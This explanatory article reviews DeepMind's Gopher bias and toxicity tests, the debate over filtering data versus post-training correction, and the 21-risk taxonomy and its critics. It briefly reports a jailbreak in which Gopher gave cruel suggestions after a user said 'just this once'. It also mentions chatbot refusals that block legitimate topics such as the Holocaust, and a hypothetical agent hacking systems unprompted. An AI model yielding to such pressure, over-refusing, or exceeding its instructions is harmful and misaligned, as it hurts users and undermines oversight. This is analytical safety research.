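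The prompt was easy to overcome. In parallel work, DeepMind researchers used Gopher to write hostile questions for Dialogue-Prompted Gopher, which insulted the user and told discriminatory jokes in response. In one published conversation, a user asked how to make someone's life hell. The model first objected, then offered two cruel suggestions after the user said it was fine "just this once".

DeepMind also tried further training, or fine-tuning, on about 5 billion tokens of interview-style dialogue from MassiveWeb. Across 1,400 ratings, people preferred the fine-tuned version 50% of the time, plus or minus 4 percentage points. This is limited evidence about fine-tuning. Both versions had the polite prompt, so the experiment measured only what fine-tuning added to it. The new training text was ordinary conversation that had not been selected for good behaviour, and the raters judged which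 version they preferred overall rather than which was less toxic.

### Gender and occupation

Distributional bias is bias that shows only across many outputs. A single sentence about a female nurse is harmless, but a model that nearly always makes nurses female has learned a stereotype. To measure this, Rae and colleagues gave each model openings such as "The nurse was a" for 76 occupations and compared the probabilities of gendered words as the next word:

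B(occupation) = log [ Σ P(female terms | opening) / Σ P(male terms | opening) ]

The sums include words such as *woman*, *mother* and *girlfriend* and their male counterparts. If the female terms have a total probability of 6% after "The nurse was a" and the male terms 3%, then B = ln(6/3) ≈ 0.69. If the figures for "carpenter" are reversed, B ≈ −0.69. The plain average of the two is zero, which would hide both stereotypes, so DeepMind averaged the absolute values, which gives 0.69 here.

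Gopher leaned towards women for about a third of the occupations, with an average B of 0.52, and towards men for the rest, with an average of −0.74. Dietitian, receptionist and secretary leaned most strongly female, and carpenter, sheriff and chief most strongly male. Doctor and scientist were nearly neutral.

The effect of model size on gender bias depended on the wording of the prompt. With "The {occupation} was a", bias fell slightly as models grew, but the trend disappeared with "is" in place of "was", so it is weak evidence about a model's behaviour in general. Counting only the words "male" and "female" also made the measured bias much smaller.

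Winogender tests the same stereotypes through grammar. In "The technician told the customer he had completed the repair", the model has to decide whether "he" means the technician or the customer. Overall accuracy rose from 53.3% for the smallest model to 71.4% for Gopher, with most of the gain coming after 7.1 billion parameters. DeepMind used US labour statistics to separate sentences that fit a gender stereotype from those that break one, and later gave Chinchilla the same test:

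| Sentences | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| All | 71.4% | 78.3% |
| Male pronoun, fits stereotype | 76.7% | 80.0% |
| Male pronoun, breaks stereotype | 59.2% | 62.5% |
| Female pronoun, fits stereotype | 75.8% | 82.5% |
| Female pronoun, breaks stereotype | 66.7% | 76.7% |
| Neutral pronoun | 75.0% | 84.2% |

Chinchilla was more accurate than Gopher in every row, but both models scored 17.5 percentage points lower on male pronouns that broke a stereotype than on those that fit one. For female pronouns, the gap shrank from 9.1 points with Gopher to 5.8 with Chinchilla. The scores in the four stereotype rows are all multiples of 1/120, so each row probably covers only 120 sentences. Chinchilla's gain on male pronouns that break a stereotype would then be four more correct answers.

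### Sentiment towards groups

To test for bias in sentiment, the team filled templates such as "The {attribute} person could" with different religions and races, and used similar templates for countries and occupations. Each model wrote 100 completions per prompt, and a Google classifier scored them from negative (0) to positive (1). The researchers then measured how far each group's distribution of scores was from the distribution for all groups combined. Differences between groups showed no clear trend with model size.

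Some groups scored noticeably lower, including atheists, sheriffs and the Middle Eastern countries in the test. A low score need not mean hostility. Completions about Syria often contained "flee" and "escape", which reflect a real war, and forcing all countries to have the same score could erase that history. Both "Black" and "White" scored low among the races. "White" appeared alongside "racist" and "privilege", probably because writers tend to mention that someone is white only when race is the subject.

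### African American English

The team tested how well the models predict text in different dialects, which matters to people who use a model in their own dialect. They measured perplexity on two sets of tweets that earlier researchers had collected, one closer to African American English and one closer to white Americans' usage. Every model predicted the first set less well. Perplexity fell on both sets as models grew, but at about the same rate, so the gap did not close. The two sets also differed in content, which may account for part of the gap.

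Newer studies control for content better and still find dialect bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and Pooja C. (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used tweets that express the same intent in Standard American and African American English, and recorded which stereotypical traits models linked to each. The bias was stronger when a model compared the two versions directly, so tests that show one text at a time may understate it. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) found that six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, favored standard-dialect continuations even when the preceding text was in African American English. Multiple negatives, as in "ain't nobody", triggered this most strongly.

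The problem also appears in models from developers outside the United States. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026) tested ten models from several parts of the world. Nine attached more negative adjectives to speakers of African American English in a scenario about neighbours, and all ten did in one about roommates. In *Evaluating the Usage of African-American Vernacular English in Large Language Models*, Dunlap and McCoy (2026) asked three models to write in the dialect, and the models reproduced stereotypes about African Americans.

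Training after the main run has not solved this, and may have hidden part of it. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier research in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 gave positive descriptions when a prompt named a racial group but negative ones when only the dialect suggested that group. The gap was especially wide in these models, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect made the bias worse, even after safety training. The two results are compatible if developers have trained models to be careful about race but not about dialect.

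### Filter the data or correct the model?

Rae and colleagues argued that developers should deal with many harms after pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They gave three reasons:

- Pre-training is expensive and therefore rare, so a mistake in the data takes a long time to correct.
- The right behaviour depends on the application. A chatbot should avoid abuse, but a translation program may have to reproduce it accurately.
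- One model may both write text and judge it, and a judge needs to have seen toxic text.

DeepMind's researchers generally preferred to address harms after pre-training. They made exceptions for leaks of private information and for poor performance in some languages and for some social groups, which they thought developers could tackle during pre-training. They also called any claim that a harm is best handled later "empirical". If later correction fails, the mistake stays in the model until someone trains a new one.

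Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested the idea behind the third reason directly. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4 and added posts from 4chan, a web forum notorious for abuse, until these made up between 0% and 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of reducing toxicity. The table gives toxicity on a scale of 0 to 100 for two sets of prompts, Toxigen first and RealToxicityPrompts second:

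| Correction after pre-training | No 4chan | 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 / 31.2 | 49.5 / 46.1 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 / 31.0 | 29.1 / 24.8 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 39.3 / 28.0 | 37.6 / 25.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 / 29.7 | 27.5 / 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 / 24.8 | 16.3 / 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 / 13.3 | 2.6 / 7.1 |

The model with 4chan data started out more toxic but ended up less toxic after every correction. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from a pattern associated with toxicity. The team found that this pattern was easier to pick out in the model that had seen more toxic text. The benefit of steering shrank when 4chan made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering also made the 4chan model worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from about 14 to 25.

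The result supports DeepMind's argument, but the models were small and trained on at most 25.7 billion tokens, and their outputs were scored by Perspective API. Training data that is 10% 4chan also contains far more abuse than MassiveText did, so the study doesn't show that DeepMind's own mixture was a good one.

Other experiments support intervening during pre-training, though not necessarily by deleting text. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens. Some models saw only safe text. Others also saw harmful text rewritten to explain the danger, along with examples of refusals. With ordinary text generation, the models that had seen only safe text were the most likely to go along with harmful requests straight after pre-training. The paper also summarises evidence that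 corrections made only after pre-training are brittle, as DeepMind's caveat allowed, because they often affect just the first few tokens of an answer and fine-tuning on harmless data can undo them.

Rewriting toxic text could remove the abuse but keep the information. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) had a language model find and rewrite only the toxic passages in a collection. With the cleaned text, the probability of toxic output from the largest GPT-2 model fell from 0.42 to 0.18. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies a similar method to 4chan discussions, and *Safety Pretraining* (2025) adds explanations of why the material is harmful. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports a related result for text about AI itself, where adding documents in which AI systems behave well helped more than removing discussion of systems that behave badly.

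The strongest evidence for deleting training data concerns dangerous knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), filtering the training data of 6.9-billion-parameter models suppressed targeted capabilities, and the effect withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) also considers filtering the safer option while later safeguards remain weak. But these results don't carry over easily to toxicity. A model can't explain a dangerous technique it has never learned, but it may still be rude if it has never seen abuse, and it will be worse at recognising rudeness in others.

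Deleting text from training data can make a scarce dialect scarcer. *Dialect vs Demographics* reports that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major training collections, and that filters remove a disproportionate amount of it. Reward models, which score answers during later training, also tend to give it lower scores. Correcting the model after pre-training can therefore compound the shortage in the data, which supports DeepMind's decision to treat poor performance for some groups as a pre-training problem.

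Developers now often combine the two approaches. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model whose developers filtered sexual content and personal data out of the pre-training text. They then trained a separate copy of the model on safety principles and used it as one of two teachers for the final version.

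## The taxonomy of 21 risks

DeepMind's tests of Gopher, on toxicity, bias and dialect, covered a small part of the harms a language model could cause. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021) describes a wider set of 21 risks in six areas and suggests ways to reduce them.

### How the team drew up the list

The work ran from autumn 2020 to summer 2021, starting at about the same time as Gopher's training. The team collected possible risks from AI ethics, AI safety, linguistics, race and gender studies, and research on technology and society, as well as from civil society groups and news reports. It added others from its own experience. *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), a revised version for a conference, describes workshops among DeepMind researchers and a literature review that deepened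 the analysis and checked for gaps. All 23 authors worked at DeepMind, and three also worked at universities. They left work with outside partners and affected communities for later.

The taxonomy labels eleven risks "observed" and ten "anticipated". "Observed" means that the team had already seen evidence of the risk in 2021. "Anticipated" means that it wanted further analysis of how likely the risk was and when it would matter.

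| Area | How the harm arises | Observed | Anticipated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | Stereotypes and unfair discrimination; exclusionary norms; toxic language; worse performance for some languages and groups | – |
| Information hazards | The model reveals private or dangerous information that its training text contains or implies | Leaking private information | Correctly inferring private information; leaking or inferring other sensitive information |
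| Misinformation | The model gives high probability to false or poor information | False or misleading information; material harm from it, as in medicine or law; leading users to unethical or illegal acts | – |
| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | – | Cheaper disinformation; fraud and manipulation; code for cyberattacks or weapons; illegitimate surveillance and censorship |
| Human-computer interaction | Users hold conversations with the model and may trust it too much | Stereotypes implied by an assistant's gender or ethnicity | Over-reliance on human-like systems; exploiting users' trust |
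| Automation, access and environment | Widely used applications benefit some groups more than others | Environmental harm from running models; unequal access to benefits | Inequality and worse jobs; undermining creative work |

An exclusionary norm is a definition that leaves people out, such as describing a family as a married man and woman with children.

The taxonomy labelled some risks "observed" because researchers had seen a model do something that could hurt people, even though nobody had been hurt. For the risk that models lead users to unethical acts, the evidence was that GPT-3 did barely better than guessing when it matched virtues to descriptions of behaviour. For material harm, the team cited a test in which a medical chatbot based on GPT-3 told a fictitious patient to commit suicide.

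### One risk from cause to remedy

The entry on leaking private information has firmer evidence. Language models memorise some of their training text, and larger ones memorise more. That text can include private details through no fault of the person concerned, for instance when someone else posted them online. Researchers who sampled text from GPT-2 estimated that at least 0.1% of the samples repeated training text word for word. Some of the repeated text contained personal information, which the researchers obtained without having to trick the model.

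To illustrate the risk, Weidinger and colleagues imagined a user who asks for a Facebook employee's address and phone number and gets the street address. They also cited a real chatbot, Scatter Lab's Lee Luda, which gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. Scatter Lab then faced a class-action lawsuit and a fine for collecting user data without consent. The harm resembles doxing, which means publishing a person's private details to intimidate or humiliate them.

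A developer can remove private data before training, restrict access to the model, or train it with differential privacy, which limits how much anyone can learn about one individual from the trained model. The team doubted that removing private data or using differential privacy was practical for text collected from across the web. In the 2022 version, Weidinger and colleagues noted that researchers had so far fine-tuned only small language models with differential privacy.

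A model might also infer a user's religion or sexual orientation from their writing, even if its training text contains no data about that person. To the user, this may look just like a leak of private data. Deleting the user's data from the training text wouldn't prevent it, because the model learned the pattern from other people's data. The developer would have to stop the application from making such inferences.

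### Tracing a risk to its origin

Weidinger and colleagues traced the risks to six sources: the choice of training data, the model's robustness against leaks, the way it learns, the computing power it needs, the uses people choose, and access to applications.

"Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models" traced misinformation to the way models learn. They learn which sentences are likely, and a likely sentence need not be true. A model that has seen only the true sentences "Leila owns a car" and "Max owns a cat" may still assign a high probability to "Leila owns a cat". Cleaner data would therefore help only partly, and the team expected that larger models would not fully solve the problem either. The team also warned that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will rely on it more.

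Because that last risk depends on users as well as the model, Rae and colleagues called in the public announcement for research on how people interact with language models. A benchmark that counts false statements doesn't measure whether people believe them.

Knowing where a risk originates only partly shows how to address it, because a fix at a later stage may be easier. A fix can also make another risk worse. Toxicity classifiers are biased against African American English, so a developer who filters with one may get a model that is less abusive but works less well for speakers of the dialect. Abusive language and worse performance for some groups both belong to the taxonomy's first area. Refusals can do similar damage. If a chatbot won't discuss the Holocaust because the subject attracts hate speech, its users can't learn about the Holocaust from it. Energy savings from more efficient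 training may also disappear if the lower cost encourages developers to build larger models.

### What the team left out

The taxonomy covers risks from operating language models and excludes harms from training them, such as poor working conditions for data labellers, ethical problems in hardware supply chains and energy use. The 380 tonnes of emissions from training Gopher therefore fall outside its scope, though the 2022 version gives the figure in a footnote. Evidence on the energy used to run models was weaker and consisted mostly of statements by Amazon and Nvidia that 80 to 90% of machine-learning computation went into using models. This is weak evidence about language models in particular.

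The team also left out risks that depended on superintelligence or on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to other work on them. It excluded models that combine language with images or robotics because they need separate assessments. It also did not examine benefits. A full ethical evaluation would have to weigh benefits against risks, so the taxonomy alone is not enough to decide whether a model is worth building.

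### Criticism

*Not My Voice!* (2024), a study of speech generators, contains the most pointed criticism. It argues that general taxonomies don't state the reasons for their categories, which makes them hard to compare or adapt. It finds "malicious use" too broad to act on, and notes that impersonation, which DeepMind grouped with fraud, isn't always fraudulent. It also objects that taxonomies drawn from the literature don't show how harms come about.

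DeepMind did give a mechanism for each area, but the objection holds for malicious uses, where the mechanism is that people intentionally use the model to cause harm. That only restates the category, so it doesn't help a developer decide whether to restrict access, monitor accounts or train the model to refuse.

Other critics accept taxonomies but warn of their limits. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) considers them useful as an overview but too broad for documenting a particular system, since some harms arise only with certain models in certain settings. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) advises companies not to rely on a single taxonomy because each will probably miss something. It also cites DeepMind's taxonomy, which had 23 authors, as a sign of how much work it takes to produce one.

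Another worry is that a developer wrote the taxonomy. *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (Domínguez Hernández, Krishna and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a company that finds racial bias in its hiring software. Policymakers may worry about rights and equality, while the company may worry more about its reputation. The example is about companies in general, and DeepMind's taxonomy does describe harm to people rather than to DeepMind. But the paper also counts the exploitation of labour and natural resources among the harms of AI, and DeepMind left most of that out by excluding training. Developers also have a lot of control over these harms.

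Weidinger and colleagues had a reasonable argument for cataloguing the risks themselves. Few people outside the laboratories had direct access to large models, and DeepMind never released Gopher, so outsiders were badly placed to find problems early. The argument is stronger for risks found by probing a model than for effects on jobs or public debate, which outsiders can study just as well.

### Revision and follow-up

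The 2022 version is shorter and discusses ways to reduce each observed risk. It also cites Gopher's test results as evidence of stereotypes and offensive language. Weidinger and colleagues merged several entries and gave manipulation by human-like chatbots its own entry. The abstract still gives the total as 21 risks, but the headings now list 20.

Two labels changed between the 2021 and 2022 versions, with unequal access to benefits going from observed to anticipated and disinformation from anticipated to observed. The evidence for disinformation was largely the same. Both versions cite a study in which people found machine-written fake news hard to detect, and a student who attracted readers with a blog post written by GPT-3. But the definitions of the labels had changed, because in 2021 a risk was anticipated if it still needed real-world evidence, whereas in 2022 evidence from a language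 model was enough to make it observed.

DeepMind turned some of the same concerns into rules for Sparrow, a chatbot it built on Chinchilla in 2022. Human raters checked Sparrow's answers against 23 rules, including bans on using stereotypes, claiming to be human and giving medical advice. In 2023 Weidinger led a follow-up on evaluation, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*. It proposed testing at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people use it, and how it affects society. It also covered images, audio and video.

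### The MIT AI Risk Repository

The most visible project based on the taxonomy is a public database run by researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents. To sort them by type of harm, the researchers started with DeepMind's 2022 version of the taxonomy, which was among the most cited and most comprehensive they had found. They tried to place a sample of 100 risks in its categories, changed the categories where risks didn't fit, and repeated the process with more risks. The resulting taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains.

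| DeepMind's area in 2022 | Main additions in the repository |
|---|---|
| Discrimination, hate speech and exclusion | None |
| Information hazards | Security weaknesses in AI systems themselves |
| Misinformation | Loss of a shared sense of reality |
| Malicious uses | Weapons and mass harm more broadly |
| Human-computer interaction | Loss of human agency and autonomy |
| Environmental and socioeconomic harms | Competition between developers; failures of governance |
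| No equivalent | AI pursuing its own goals; dangerous capabilities; unreliability; lack of transparency; AI welfare and rights; risks from several AI systems interacting |

Not all of these omissions are oversights. The repository covers every kind of AI, while DeepMind deliberately excluded more distant capabilities. DeepMind's 2021 text also discussed opaque models and the loss of shared knowledge, but didn't list them as separate risks. The omission of competition between developers is harder to explain, since competition could affect how carefully a company handles all the other risks.

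The taxonomy's most dated decision is its exclusion of distant capabilities. Slattery and colleagues found that failures of AI safety and reliability were among the most common risks that did not fit DeepMind's categories, and more than 75% of the documents they reviewed discuss such failures. DeepMind's "malicious uses" category requires a person who intends harm, so an AI agent that broke into other systems without instructions would have no obvious place in the taxonomy, though it would fit in the repository's seventh domain.

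Starting from an existing framework saves time, but Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that it also creates a particular "lens". Their sources also overlap with the framework. DeepMind produced six of the 74 documents, more than any other organisation, and three of those six are the 2021 taxonomy, its revision and the 2023 follow-up. Universities produced 40, so DeepMind doesn't dominate the collection, but the overlap makes agreement between the documents weaker evidence than it would be from 74 independent sources. Neither the repository nor DeepMind's taxonomy records how likely or severe a risk is.

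Newer research still uses these categories indirectly. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026) compares 15 risks from AI agents in the workplace with ten earlier classifications, which include the repository but not DeepMind's taxonomy. Of the ten, only the repository and one other fully covered manipulative behaviour by agents.

### Four anticipated risks since 2021

**Over-reliance.** Weidinger and colleagues expected people to trust chatbots too much because chatbots seem human. In 2023, lawyers in the New York lawsuit *Mata v. Avianca* cited court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and accepted its answer. The judge imposed a $5,000 fine. The court record establishes that the lawyers relied on false output, but not that they did so because ChatGPT seemed human, and a single case can't show how common the problem is.

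**Help with cyberattacks.** In 2021 the concern was malicious code, and programs written by language models still needed human correction. Models have since become much better at programming. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024) that attackers of all kinds were already using AI to some degree. It expected AI to make attacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years, mainly by improving existing methods. The assessment doesn't show how many attacks succeeded because of AI.

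In 2021, Weidinger and colleagues wrote that a model might reveal sensitive information, for example by repeating online discussions of unfixed software flaws. In the 2022 version, they reported that Copilot, a programming assistant based on GPT-3, had revealed working API keys, which give a program access to an online service. This shows that models can disclose security-sensitive information, but not that anyone used the keys to cause harm. The team also acknowledged in 2021 that revealing sensitive information can sometimes protect people. Developers can fix a software flaw, for instance, once they know about it.

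Weidinger and colleagues thought widespread unemployment was unlikely in the short to medium term. They worried more that AI would create few well-paid jobs and many poorly paid ones, such as checking a model's output. US unemployment was about 4% or less for most of 2022 to 2024, which fits their expectation about unemployment.

But a national rate can't separate the effect of AI from everything else in the economy. It can also hide losses in particular occupations. The 2021 text cited official US projections that customer-service jobs would decline by 2029 while demand for translators grew. The rate also doesn't show whether the new jobs are worse, which was the team's main concern.
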